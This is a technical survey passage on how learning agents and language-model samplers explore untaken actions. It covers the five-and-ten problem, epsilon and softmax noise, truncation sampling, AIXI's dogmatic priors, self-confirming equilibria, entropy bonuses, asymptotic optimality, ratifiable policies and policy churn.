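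*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes delusions in which a sequence model mistakes its own actions for information about the task. In an invented example, a model learns from records of people who knew which of two doors hid a prize and opened the correct one 95% of the time. The records don't include what the people knew, and the model doesn't know where the prize is. If it draws "left" at random, it still predicts with 95% confidence that the prize is on the left, and it would be equally confident about the right door after drawing "right". Both action counterfactuals are wrong because each door has the prize half the time, and drawing more often would not fix them.

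*Shaking the foundations* proposes fixing the problem by treating each action as an intervention once the model has generated it, so that the model learns about the task only from the action's effects. This requires a causal model or suitable training signals. The problem does not arise if no hidden factor influenced both the recorded actions and their results, and the paper suggests that it may have little effect in many practical domains.

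In the proof-based form of the five-and-ten problem, the agent must derive a fact about its own choice and use it to evaluate the alternative. This can't happen in a value network, which doesn't predict its own choice, or in a policy network, which doesn't evaluate alternatives. Either network can still settle on the $5 because it has too little experience with the $10, but only the value network would have a wrong estimate.

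A sequence model can do both. It assigns a probability to its own next action, and a program can insert a different action into its input and obtain a prediction of what follows. The Bayesian agent's 0/0 does not arise, because the network computes the prediction directly from the text instead of dividing one probability by another. But the network extrapolates this prediction from training text that resembles the case. If agents in that text mostly took the action when they were confused or broken, the model may repeat the cosmic-ray error and predict that the action will go badly.

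Most language-model agents combine two of these designs. Meulemans and colleagues note that developers usually train a predictor first, then use it only as the starting point for a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The finished system picks actions like a policy network, but when it writes out its reasoning, it can still compare predicted consequences, including those of an action it has already ruled out. It therefore comes closest to the original problem.

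### Forced noise and noise that depends on the scores

*Epsilon-greedy* choice is the simplest form of epsilon-exploration in trained agents. With probability ε the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the *greedy action*, the one with the highest estimated value. If ε is 0.05 and there are four actions, each non-greedy action has probability 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and the greedy action has 0.95 + 0.0125 = 0.9625. Bell and colleagues exclude the greedy action from the random draw, which gives each of the others 0.0167. Under both conventions, all non-greedy actions are equally likely, however low their estimated values.

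Each action's share of ε shrinks as the number of actions grows. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) studies systems such as recommendation engines, whose catalogues may contain millions of items. With a million items, an ε of 0.05 gives each one a chance of one in 20 million. Long plans have a similar difficulty. If success requires three particular non-greedy actions in a row, the agent with four actions tries that sequence one time in 512,000.

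The other common rule turns scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function. If action *i* has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. Only the gaps between scores matter. An action that scores 10 below its only rival has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the gap counts as 20, and the chance drops to about 1 in 485 million.

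Language models apply the same formula to tokens, the words and word fragments that make up their text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a customer-support agent that has four options for its next step, each represented by one token.

| Option | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
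| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Default temperatures differ enough to matter for rare choices. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports 0.6 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 for llama.cpp (a program for running models on one's own computer) and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces. For a score gap of 10, the chances of choosing the lower-scoring option are about 1 in 17 million, 1 in 268,000 and 1 in 22,000, respectively.

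With softmax noise, the time an agent takes to correct an underestimate grows exponentially with the size of the error. The earlier agent values the $10 bill at $0 and gives that estimate the weight of one observation. With a forced 1% chance of each bill, it needed 200 rounds on average to correct itself. If it applies softmax to its estimates instead, the gap of 5 between them gives the $10 bill a chance of 1 in 149 at temperature 1, and 1 in 22,000 at temperature 0.5. Almost all of the delay comes before the first try, because that try makes the two estimates equal and a second follows within about two rounds. If a programmer counts the rewards in cents, the gap becomes 500, and even at temperature 1 the agent will never try the $10 bill in practice.

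Epsilon noise is imposed from outside the policy and stays the same until someone changes the setting. Softmax noise depends on the policy's own scores, so training can shrink it. Fixing the temperature does not prevent this, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature.

Wang and colleagues found that training can undo such a change. Before training a language model with 2 billion parameters on mathematics problems, they divided its scores by 1.2. This raised its average *entropy* from 0.30 to 0.40. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and it is zero when one choice is certain. When the model drew its training answers from its full probabilities, entropy fell back to 0.30 within 50 steps.

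Many algorithms counter the loss of randomness by giving the agent a bonus for keeping its policy random. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, in which the agent maximizes the sum over time of r + αH, where r is the reward, H is the entropy of its policy and α sets the size of the bonus. For a single choice, the best policy under this objective is the softmax of the true rewards with α as the temperature. An agent that values both bills correctly would therefore still take the $5 one time in 149 if α were 1.

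Current methods often adjust α automatically to keep the entropy near a target. Zhan and colleagues consider a uniform target too rigid, so they set a budget for the total entropy over a whole sequence of actions. They chose a smaller budget for two simulated robots that fall over easily when their movements are too random.

An entropy target does not ensure that an agent will ever take a particular action. A policy that chooses equally among three actions and never takes a fourth has 79% of the maximum entropy for four actions, so an agent could meet a high target and still never take the $10 bill.

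### What truncation removes

Language-model software often changes the probabilities once more before the draw. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale the rest. In the customer-support example at temperature 1, a *p* of 0.95 keeps the first three options, which add up to 98.1%, and the chance of a denial falls from 1.9% to zero. If the most probable option alone reaches *p*, the choice becomes certain. At temperature 0.5, for example, a *p* of 0.85 leaves only the order lookup.

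*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. It is the limit of softmax sampling as the temperature approaches zero. Software usually treats a temperature of 0 as a special case because the formula would divide by zero. Outputs can still vary at that setting for reasons unrelated to sampling.

*Control the Temperature* (2025) includes *epsilon-sampling*, a truncation method that keeps only tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold ε. The name is confusing because the exploration clause in Garrabrant's agent does the opposite, taking an action when the action's probability falls below ε.

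Developers truncate because an occasional improbable token can spoil a text, but the benefit depends on the model. *Temperature Fragility* compared six truncation settings with plain sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On models that kept their accuracy as the temperature rose, no truncation method did better than plain sampling at temperature 0.7 or 1.0. Leaving rare tokens available seems to do little harm in those models, although these tests contain no irreversible actions.

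Truncation during training can change the probability of an action that the agent never takes. Under exact sampling, adding the same constant *c* to every advantage makes no difference on average. Each token's score gets a push upward whenever the model draws it and a smaller push downward at every draw, and these balance. A truncated token never gets the upward pushes. Wang and colleagues show that the average change in a token's score is then

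ηc(μ − π),

where π is the model's probability for the token and μ is its probability after truncation. For the denial in the customer-support example, π is 0.019 and μ is 0. Its score falls if *c* is positive and rises if *c* is negative, though the agent has learned nothing about denials in either case.

Such a constant can arise by accident. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it came from how answers over the length limit were handled. Counting them as failures produced a negative shift and raised entropy, while leaving them out of the update produced a positive shift and lowered entropy. With exact sampling, the two treatments had indistinguishable effects on entropy. In the longer truncated runs that counted these answers as failures, entropy rose so far that accuracy on unseen problems fell from 45.8% to zero by step 50. The added randomness came from the sampling method and gave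 the model no better information about neglected options.

Developers can avoid the mismatch directly by applying the sampler's truncation in the training step as well, or by switching truncation off during training, as in *Stale but Stable* (2026). Wang and colleagues surveyed training software, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that included sampling details, seven had an uncorrected mismatch in truncation or temperature during training.

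### From random tokens to different actions

A language-model agent samples tokens, but only some differences between tokens change what it does. Hydari and Iqbal describe a loop in which the model writes text, a program parses the text into an action such as a search or a refund, and the result becomes part of the next input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens, and many of them could lead to the same refund. An action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that produce it. Token entropy can therefore be high even when the action is almost certain, but a single different token can also change what the agent does from then on.

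A *reasoning model* writes out its reasoning at length before it answers or acts. Wang and colleagues allowed a model with 9 billion parameters up to 8,192 tokens for a mathematics problem whose final answer takes only a few. Most of the random draws therefore occur in the reasoning, which has usually determined the action before the model writes it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reasons its way to taking the $5 bill in 3% of runs, and that it slips and acts against its own conclusion one time in 22,000. It then takes the $5 in about 3% of runs. Only about one in 700 of those cases is a slip, and the rest are more like changes of mind.

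A deviation that starts in the agent's reasoning is more representative of a deliberate choice than one forced by a random draw, because the agent's later steps fit the action. An agent forced down the wrong path may simply turn back. But whatever swayed the reasoning is also present when the agent acts. If the model mostly takes the $5 after misreading the question, the results of taking the $5 will include the effects of the misreading, just as the right turns caused by cosmic rays included the effects of the damage. The deviation is also easier to predict, because the model's input when it chooses includes its reasoning, which already indicates what it will do.

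### Who can predict the draw

The randomness in these systems normally comes from a *pseudorandom number generator*, a deterministic program that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence that looks random. In Hydari and Iqbal's explanation of sampling, the software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range, and picks the option whose segment contains it. In the customer-support example at temperature 1, the number 0.5 selects the order lookup and 0.7 selects escalation.

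The network's inputs don't include the seed or the generated number, so its scores can't reflect which option the draw will select. The agent is deterministic to someone who has the weights, the input, the settings and the state of the generator, and who can reproduce the same numerical conditions, because they can calculate the output exactly. In hosted services, the seed alone is usually not enough, because the other requests processed alongside a given request can slightly change its probabilities before the draw.

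Bell and colleagues assume a predictor that can learn an agent's action probabilities, for example from its source code, but cannot foresee which action the agent will draw. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a box holds either 10 or nothing, and the agent can take the box alone or take it together with a smaller prize of 5. The probability that the box is full equals the agent's probability of taking the box alone.

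As in Garrabrant's version, exploration makes the wrong choice look better. An agent that leaves the smaller prize 1% of the time averages 0.1 when it leaves the prize and 5.1 when it takes it. A predictor with the seed could instead fill the box exactly when the agent is about to leave the smaller prize. The averages would then be 10 and 5, so exploration would make leaving it look better. But a predictor's access to the seed can also hurt the agent, since an opponent with the seed would win every round of matching pennies.

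### Whether sibling runs supply the missing experience

Training has its own random seeds, which can affect the starting weights, the order of the data and the actions the agent tries, so two runs of the same program can produce different agents. Zhan and colleagues report that five runs of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a simulated humanoid robot had an average return of 6,869 and a standard deviation of 1,563. Their own algorithm averaged 12,542 with a standard deviation of 280.

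*Checkpoints*, the copies of a network that developers save during a run, can differ from each other as much as separate runs do. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, two runs with different seeds both had an entropy of about 0.2 after 40 to 45 steps. By step 100, one had reached 0.87 and the other 0.40.

In a family of such agents, one might take the $5 bill while another takes the $10. The second agent's result normally doesn't change any of the first agent's weights, so variation between runs gives the first agent no feedback, however large the variation is. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns from exploration by simpler agents because its market has access to what those agents received.

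Earlier checkpoints of the same run are a closer equivalent to the inductor's simpler agents. Each update starts from the previous weights, so the network keeps some of what a more exploratory version learned. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm also has a *replay buffer*, a store of past situations, actions and rewards. The current network can keep learning from a record of taking the $10 bill after its policy has stopped taking it, as long as the record remains in the buffer.

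Developers can connect siblings by training one agent on another's records. Aouali studies learning from logs that a different policy produced. A standard method multiplies each recorded reward by the new policy's probability of taking the action, divided by the old policy's probability. If the sibling took the $10 only 1% of the time and the new policy would always take it, the method multiplies the reward in each of those records by 100, and the estimate varies widely from one set of logs to another. If the sibling never took the $10, the logs contain no records of that action to reweight.

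Another approach fits a model of the rewards and extrapolates to actions missing from the logs, which can bias the estimates. Aouali's version assumes that actions share hidden factors, so it uses evidence about one action to estimate the rewards of others. Its estimate for an action the old policy never tried is therefore only as accurate as the assumed similarity between actions.

Agents built from the same base model are likely to behave alike. Under Meulemans and colleagues' theory, an agent that predicts itself along with its surroundings may therefore also gain evidence about its own behaviour from another agent built from that model, but only by observing that agent.

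Without any of these connections, variation between runs can still help the developer, even though the agents learn nothing from it. If five independent runs each have an even chance of settling on the $5, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 32. Otherwise, a developer who compares their earnings can keep one that takes the $10. But real runs share a reward, a training program and often data, so their errors may not be independent. For example, when Wang and colleagues counted overlong answers as failures under truncated sampling, entropy passed 0.5 at step 17 with every seed they tried.

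## When learning theory says wrong beliefs about untaken actions survive

An agent that keeps a table of estimates and gets no records from other agents can correct its estimate for an action only by taking that action. A learning version of the five-and-ten problem shows how long this can take. An agent repeatedly chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It correctly rates the $5 bill at 5 but rates the $10 bill at 0. Each time it takes a bill, it moves its estimate for that bill a tenth of the way towards the payoff.

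If the agent is greedy, it takes the $5, receives exactly what it expected, and has nothing to revise. Every later round is the same, so it never corrects its error. If it instead rated a worthless bill at 20, it would take that bill 14 times, until its estimate fell below 5, and then switch to the $5. Overestimating an action leads the agent to take it and collect evidence against the estimate, so the errors that last are underestimates.

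Now suppose the agent explores with ε = 0.01 and the random draw includes both bills. It then takes the $10 with probability 0.005, or once in 200 rounds on average. Each try moves the estimate for the $10 a tenth of the remaining distance to 10, so after *n* tries the estimate is 10(1 − 0.9^n). This is 4.69 after six tries and 5.22 after seven, so it passes the estimate for the $5 on the seventh try, after an average of 7 × 200 = 1,400 rounds.

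With softmax choice at temperature 0.5, the agent is less likely to take the $10 the further its estimate Q of that action's value lies below 5. The average wait for the next try is 1 + exp((5 − Q)/0.5) rounds.

| Tries so far | Estimate for the $10 | Average wait for the next try, ε = 0.01 | Average wait for the next try, softmax at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 22,027 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 200 | 2,982 |
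| 2 | 1.90 | 200 | 494 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 200 | 99 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 200 | 24 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 200 | 7 |
| 6 | 4.69 | 200 | 3 |
| Total | | 1,400 | about 25,600 |

The wait for the first try makes up 86% of the softmax total. At temperature 1, the whole correction takes about 250 rounds, which is faster than with epsilon-exploration. At temperature 0.25, the first try alone takes 485 million rounds on average. At any fixed setting above zero, the wrong estimate eventually disappears. An agent without forced noise is not guaranteed to correct its estimate, even if it reasons far better than a learner that uses a two-entry table.

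### Beliefs that no observation contradicts

The idealized agent AIXI gives every computable environment a nonzero probability, so it allows for the possibility that the $10 bill is good. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can stay stuck on an arbitrary policy if it starts with the wrong probabilities (its prior).

This *dogmatic prior*, which lies behind the earlier example of an agent that fears hell (a reward of zero forever), can enforce any computable policy. Until the agent first departs from that policy, the environment behaves just as the agent would otherwise expect.

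Suppose the policy is to take the $5 every time, the $5 and $10 bills are worth 0.5 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent gives hell a probability of 99%. Taking the $5 is worth 0.5 a round, while switching is worth at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the agent keeps taking the $5. It receives 0.5 each round whether or not hell exists, so Bayes' rule leaves the 99% unchanged even after a million rounds. Taking the $10 once and receiving its reward would refute the belief, but the agent has no reason to risk it.

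Leike and Hutter draw two corollaries. For any computable policy, some prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well or as badly as that policy in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a prior under which AIXI follows it. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), AIXI departs from such a policy only if it expects very little from following it, because then it has little to lose. In the example with the bills, that would happen only if the $5 came to be worth less than 0.01.

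The dogmatic prior is a worst case. It proves that assigning positive probability to every computable environment is not enough, but it doesn't show that a natural prior would cause the same trouble. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a milder example, without a hell, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the change never happening and divides the rest among the possible rounds, with early ones more likely. It values each round's reward 10% less than the previous round's. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for leaving it alone, so the agent should explore. But if it tries on round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will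 ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again.

If the action starts yielding reward on round 200, the agent gets half the reward it could for the rest of its existence. It made no error in reasoning, and its prior was unremarkable. It stopped trying the action because it expected to lose more reward by testing it than the information would gain, and without trying it, the agent could not learn that the situation had changed.

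### Equilibria that rest on untested beliefs

Game theorists have studied the same situation with several agents. Meulemans and colleagues describe the *subjective Nash equilibrium*, a concept from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything the agent observes while all the agents follow their policies. Neither condition restricts what an agent believes about situations that never occur.

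Under this definition, any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium with suitable beliefs, as long as the agents have to learn what rewards their actions bring. Each agent can correctly predict what happens if it follows its policy, but expect the lowest possible reward forever after any deviation. It then never sees evidence against its beliefs and never expects to gain by deviating. The policies have to be deterministic because an agent that mixed two actions would see the results of both and drop the worse one. Always taking the $5 and always taking the $10 are both equilibria of this kind.

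Whether an agent has to learn its rewards matters a good deal. Kalai and Lehrer also studied repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move. In these games, for every subjective Nash equilibrium, some ordinary Nash equilibrium produces the same observed play, so wrong beliefs about unplayed moves do not lead to any new behaviour. A player that knows its payoffs cannot be wrong about what the $10 bill is worth. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this equivalence fails in general reinforcement learning, where an agent also has beliefs about its rewards. Bayesian agents whose priors include the truth still come to predict their observations accurately, but they have no general guarantee of acting well, because an agent that always takes the $5 can predict the result accurately whatever it believes about the $10.

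Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *self-confirming equilibrium* (1993) is a closely related concept, standard in economics. Each player responds as well as possible to beliefs that fit everything the player observes in equilibrium, but those beliefs may be wrong about how the others would respond to a move that nobody makes. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player responds as well as possible to what the others would actually do.

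### Agents that predict their own behaviour

AIXI values an action by assuming it will choose optimally afterwards, which requires it to plan ahead. *Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. It has a model of the environment and a model of itself, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it then behaves as its self-model predicts.

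This creates a new way to undervalue an untaken action. Suppose a $5 bill lies in a hall, and a closed room off the hall contains a $10 bill and a blank sheet of paper. The agent knows what is in the room but has never gone in, and its self-model gives only a 30% chance that it would take the $10 there. It therefore values the room at $3 and takes the $5. If it went in, it would take the $10 and its self-model would improve, but it stays in the hall.

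Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI. Their argument requires the agent's self-model to include the policy that the agent actually follows, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, constructed a class of policies for which it does. The argument also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a condition they did not address. They call it technical and slightly unnatural, and report that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Off-policy situations are those that the agent's own policy does not produce, like the inside of the closed room, so the argument for convergence assumes that the agent is sensible about cases for which it has no data.

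The older 0/0 problem also arises in Meulemans and colleagues' theory when an agent's policy becomes deterministic, which leaves predictions about untaken actions undefined. They define these predictions using a sequence of models that each give every action some probability, which shrinks to zero along the sequence. The agent's belief about an untaken action is the limit of what these models predict. This resembles epsilon-exploration carried out only in the theory.

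The answer depends on how the shrinking probability is arranged. Take two copies of an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma, with invented payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for an agent that defects alone. Both copies are certain to cooperate. If the small probability goes to both defecting together, an agent that considers defecting expects its copy to defect too, so it values defection at 1 and cooperates. If the small probability goes to one agent defecting alone, the agent values defection at 5. As the probability shrinks to zero, both arrangements end in the same certainty of mutual cooperation, so observing that cooperation gives no reason to prefer either one.

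Meulemans and colleagues use the joint version to show that cooperation between copies can be an equilibrium. In a repeated version of the game, the outcome depends on the agents' prior, which includes some probability that the opponent is an exact copy. Let *m* be the chance, under the same prior, that a randomly drawn policy would defect forever against a defector. If the probability of facing a copy exceeds *m*/(1 + *m*), the agents defect for a while, become convinced that they are alike, and then cooperate forever. Otherwise they always defect. With *m* at 10%, the threshold is about 9%. An agent just below the threshold and one just above it end up in different equilibria, and neither sees any evidence that its beliefs were wrong.

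### The minimum probability under an entropy bonus

Forced exploration directly sets a minimum probability for each action. An entropy bonus, the reward that many training algorithms add for keeping a policy random, creates such a minimum indirectly. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, prove this for actor–critic learning, in which one part of the agent estimates the value of each action and another adjusts the policy to favour high-value actions.

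The proof follows *z*, the logarithm of the ratio between one action's probability and that of a reference action. If *z* is zero, the two are equally likely, and if it is −10, the reference action is about 22,000 times more likely. Under a bonus of size η, and with a suitable unit of time, *z* changes at the rate

dz/dt = D − ηz,

where D is the first action's value minus the reference action's. The difference in value pushes the probabilities apart, and the bonus pulls them back together with a force that grows as they separate. D also has a limit. If no reward is larger than R in size, and γ is the weight of the next round's reward relative to the current one, then D cannot exceed B = 2R/(1 − γ). Once *z* is further from zero than B/η, the pull is stronger than any possible push.

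A policy that starts within this range stays there, and any other policy approaches the range exponentially fast. Within it, each of M actions has a probability of at least

p = exp(−B/η) / (1 + (M − 1) exp(B/η)).

For the two bills, R is 10. If the agent cares only about the current round, B is 20. A bonus of η = 10 then guarantees each bill a probability of at least 1.6%. At η = 5 this minimum is about 1 in 3,000, and at η = 2 it is 1 in 485 million. For small bonuses, halving η roughly squares the minimum, which approaches zero as η does. The minimum also falls if the agent looks further ahead. With γ at 0.9, B rises to 200, and the minimum at η = 5 drops below 1 in 10^34.

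These are worst-case figures. The agent that rates the bills at 5 and 0 has a gap of 5, not 20. At η = 0.5, its policy would settle at about a 1 in 22,000 chance of taking the $10, the same as softmax choice at temperature 0.5. If the policy adjusts quickly after each try, correcting the estimate takes about as long as before. An entropy bonus therefore prevents a permanent error in principle, but a small bonus may leave the error in place for longer than any training run.

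The lemma holds for an idealized process in continuous time, with a separate set of probabilities for each situation and value estimates that adapt much faster than the policy. The last assumption makes the estimates accurate, so it would remove the false estimate of 0 at the start. But the proof of the minimum relies only on the limit on D, so it also covers wrong estimates whose differences stay within B. It does not cover a neural network that takes large, noisy steps and shares its weights between situations.

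Geng and colleagues also show how a bonus can help agents that are stuck despite having accurate estimates. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation keeps the environment prosperous. Any defection sends it into a state that gives no reward and has a 5% chance of recovering each round. A lone cooperator gains little because the other player's defection ruins the environment anyway. With γ at 0.9, only about half of the starting policies lead to cooperation when η is 0.5, but every starting policy that gives both actions some probability does when η is 1.5. Still larger bonuses weaken cooperation because they pull the agents away from any strong preference, including a preference for cooperating.

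### The price of trying everything

Guaranteeing that an agent will find the best action in every possible environment requires much more than giving each action a small minimum probability. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. In the strong form, the shortfall goes to zero, and in the weak form, its average over time does.

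Epsilon-exploration does not achieve this. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent with ε = 1/*t* on round *t* can miss something that is visible only at ever longer intervals. Suppose an action gives a high reward only on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent's chances of exploring on those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so on average it explores on only one of them, however long it runs. With a constant ε, the agent would try the action often enough, but it would never stop losing reward to its random choices.

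Three known agents do better. One uses Thompson sampling, and the other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn enough by exploring. Wyeth and colleagues show that agents using Thompson sampling eventually play close to a best response, even in games whose rules they do not know. Agents in a subjective equilibrium don't necessarily do this.

Cohen and colleagues prove that any strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes every event that it keeps having a real chance to cause. One such event is its own destruction, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for losing the ability to destroy itself. They regard incapacitation as a severe loss for an advanced agent, because it would take away many other abilities too. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents. The proofs assume that the environment offers no "heaven",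 a course of action that gives nearly maximal reward forever, although the three known agents behave this way even where one exists.

If an agent tries something a number of times and then stops for good, some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but would give the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent would miss that reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything forever, including courses of action that could kill it.

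Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current situation. An agent stuck in a trap that gives no reward is performing optimally, since no policy would do better there. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, which makes every mistake reversible. Under that assumption, an agent that explores without limit loses only time and reward.

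One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent such as AIXI to stop exploring for the same reason, that a test could be fatal, although this leaves it open to the lasting errors described above.

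Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, under a condition on how far ahead Mentee looks, and that it consults the mentor less and less. Its safety depends on the mentor avoiding the dangerous actions. The guarantee is also weaker than optimality, since Mentee can go on undervaluing the $10 bill if the mentor never takes it either.

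### Where exploring value learners can settle

If every mistake is reversible, an agent can explore forever and its estimates can become accurate. Bell and colleagues ask which policies such an agent can settle on when payoffs may depend on the policy as well as on the action. Their main theorem has two conditions:

- The agent becomes greedy in the limit. The chance that it takes an action whose estimate falls short of the highest by any fixed amount goes to zero.
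- The agent's estimates become accurate in the limit. If its policy settles down, its estimate for every action approaches the true value of that action given that policy.

An agent that meets both conditions can converge only to a *ratifiable policy*, which chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Otherwise, some other action would be better under the final policy, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this, and a nearly greedy agent would switch to it. The result also applies to neural networks if their estimates become accurate.

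For an agent with a table of estimates, the second condition holds if payoffs vary smoothly with the policy, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the agent takes every action infinitely often. Exploration can fade, but not too fast. The rate of 1/*n* on round *n* discussed earlier is slow enough. If the agent with the two bills instead sets ε to 1/*n*², it takes the $10 by chance less than once on average over infinitely many rounds, but it needs seven tries.

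In the ordinary five-and-ten problem, the payoffs do not depend on the policy, so always taking the $10 is the only ratifiable policy. By the theorem, an agent that never stops exploring therefore cannot settle on the $5. A weaker theorem applies if the agent's estimates are accurate only for actions it takes infinitely often. It requires the actions the agent keeps taking to be equally good, but places no condition on actions the agent has abandoned. Every deterministic policy therefore meets the requirement, including always taking the $5.

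In Newcomblike problems, meeting the stronger conditions can hurt the agent. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability that the agent takes only the box, and therefore that the box holds 10. Taking only the box pays 10*p* on average, and taking the smaller prize as well pays 10*p* + 5. At every value of *p*, the second option is better by 5. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to take both every time, which pays 5. But the agent's overall average is

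p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest, at 10, when it always takes only the box. An agent that satisfies the theorem cannot settle on that policy, just as accurate comparisons led Garrabrant's agent away from its bonus.

An agent that always took only the box and had stopped exploring could keep earning 10, as long as it valued taking both at less than 10. This estimate would be wrong under its current policy, since taking both once, unexpectedly, would pay 15. But it would be nearly right for an agent that habitually took both. Exploration would correct the agent's belief about the single action, and the agent would lose half its income as a result.

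An agent can fail to learn the best policy even when that policy is ratifiable. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. Both receive 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable. Suppose each player independently chooses *a* 1% of the time and *b* otherwise. When the agent explores by choosing *a*, its opponent almost always chooses *b*, so *a* earns 0.02 on average and *b* earns 0.99. The agent stays with *b*, although always choosing *a* would earn about twice as much. With independent exploration, *a* would earn more than *b* only if the players chose *a* more than a third of the time.

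Some learners never settle. In *Death in Damascus*, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where it predicts the traveller will be. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An epsilon-greedy agent cannot converge to it, because it always gives one city a probability of 1 − ε. Bell and colleagues simulated softmax agents in a version where one city is less dangerous, so that the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. Over 5,000 rounds, the agents reliably found this policy, provided the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also proved that in a different problem, with three actions, softmax agents that explore forever and cool slowly almost surely never converge.

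Bell and colleagues still expect value learning to be the most realistic starting point, because most real situations depend only partly on an agent's policy. In their example of a self-driving car, most of the car's surroundings respond to what it does that day, but human drivers may cut it off because they have learned that cars of its type are timid. A trial that picked a careful or an aggressive style at random each day would not measure this effect, because other drivers would not know which style to expect. One alternative they mention is to estimate the expected reward of a whole policy instead of a single action. In principle, this would let an agent compare always taking one box with always taking both. The agent would need experience of different policies, or a reliable way to extrapolate to them, and Bell and colleagues leave open how practical this is.

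## What experiments on game-playing agents show about noise and untried actions

Most agents that learn video games or board games use neural networks, so an update can change the estimate for an action the agent didn't take as well as the one it did. Experiments since 2021 show how often this happens and when it helps.

None of the agents in these experiments reasons about its own code, so the results don't show whether noise would block a Löbian proof. They are relevant to spurious counterfactuals that persist because the agent lacks data.

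### Exploration without a random draw

DQN, which DeepMind introduced in 2013, is a value network that learns to play Atari video games from the screen. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes the greedy action, the one the network rates highest, in two of DQN's descendants, DoubleDQN and R2D2. They compared each network before and after the update, using situations from the agent's own recent play. Across 15 Atari games, with three runs of each, the greedy action changed in about 9% of situations for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2.

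A DoubleDQN update uses only 32 recorded steps, so most of these changes occur in situations that the update did not include. The greedy action in each situation changes about a million times on average over the roughly 10 million updates of a full run. Specialists expected far fewer changes. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of situations, the median answer was 1,000.

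"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" attributes rapid changes in an agent's preferred actions, which it calls *policy churn*, to noisy updates in a network whose weights affect every situation at once. Churn persisted when the data and learning targets were fixed, but dropped sharply when every layer except the last was frozen. When the agent had three copies of every action, the changes were not concentrated among the copies, so interchangeable actions do not explain the churn.

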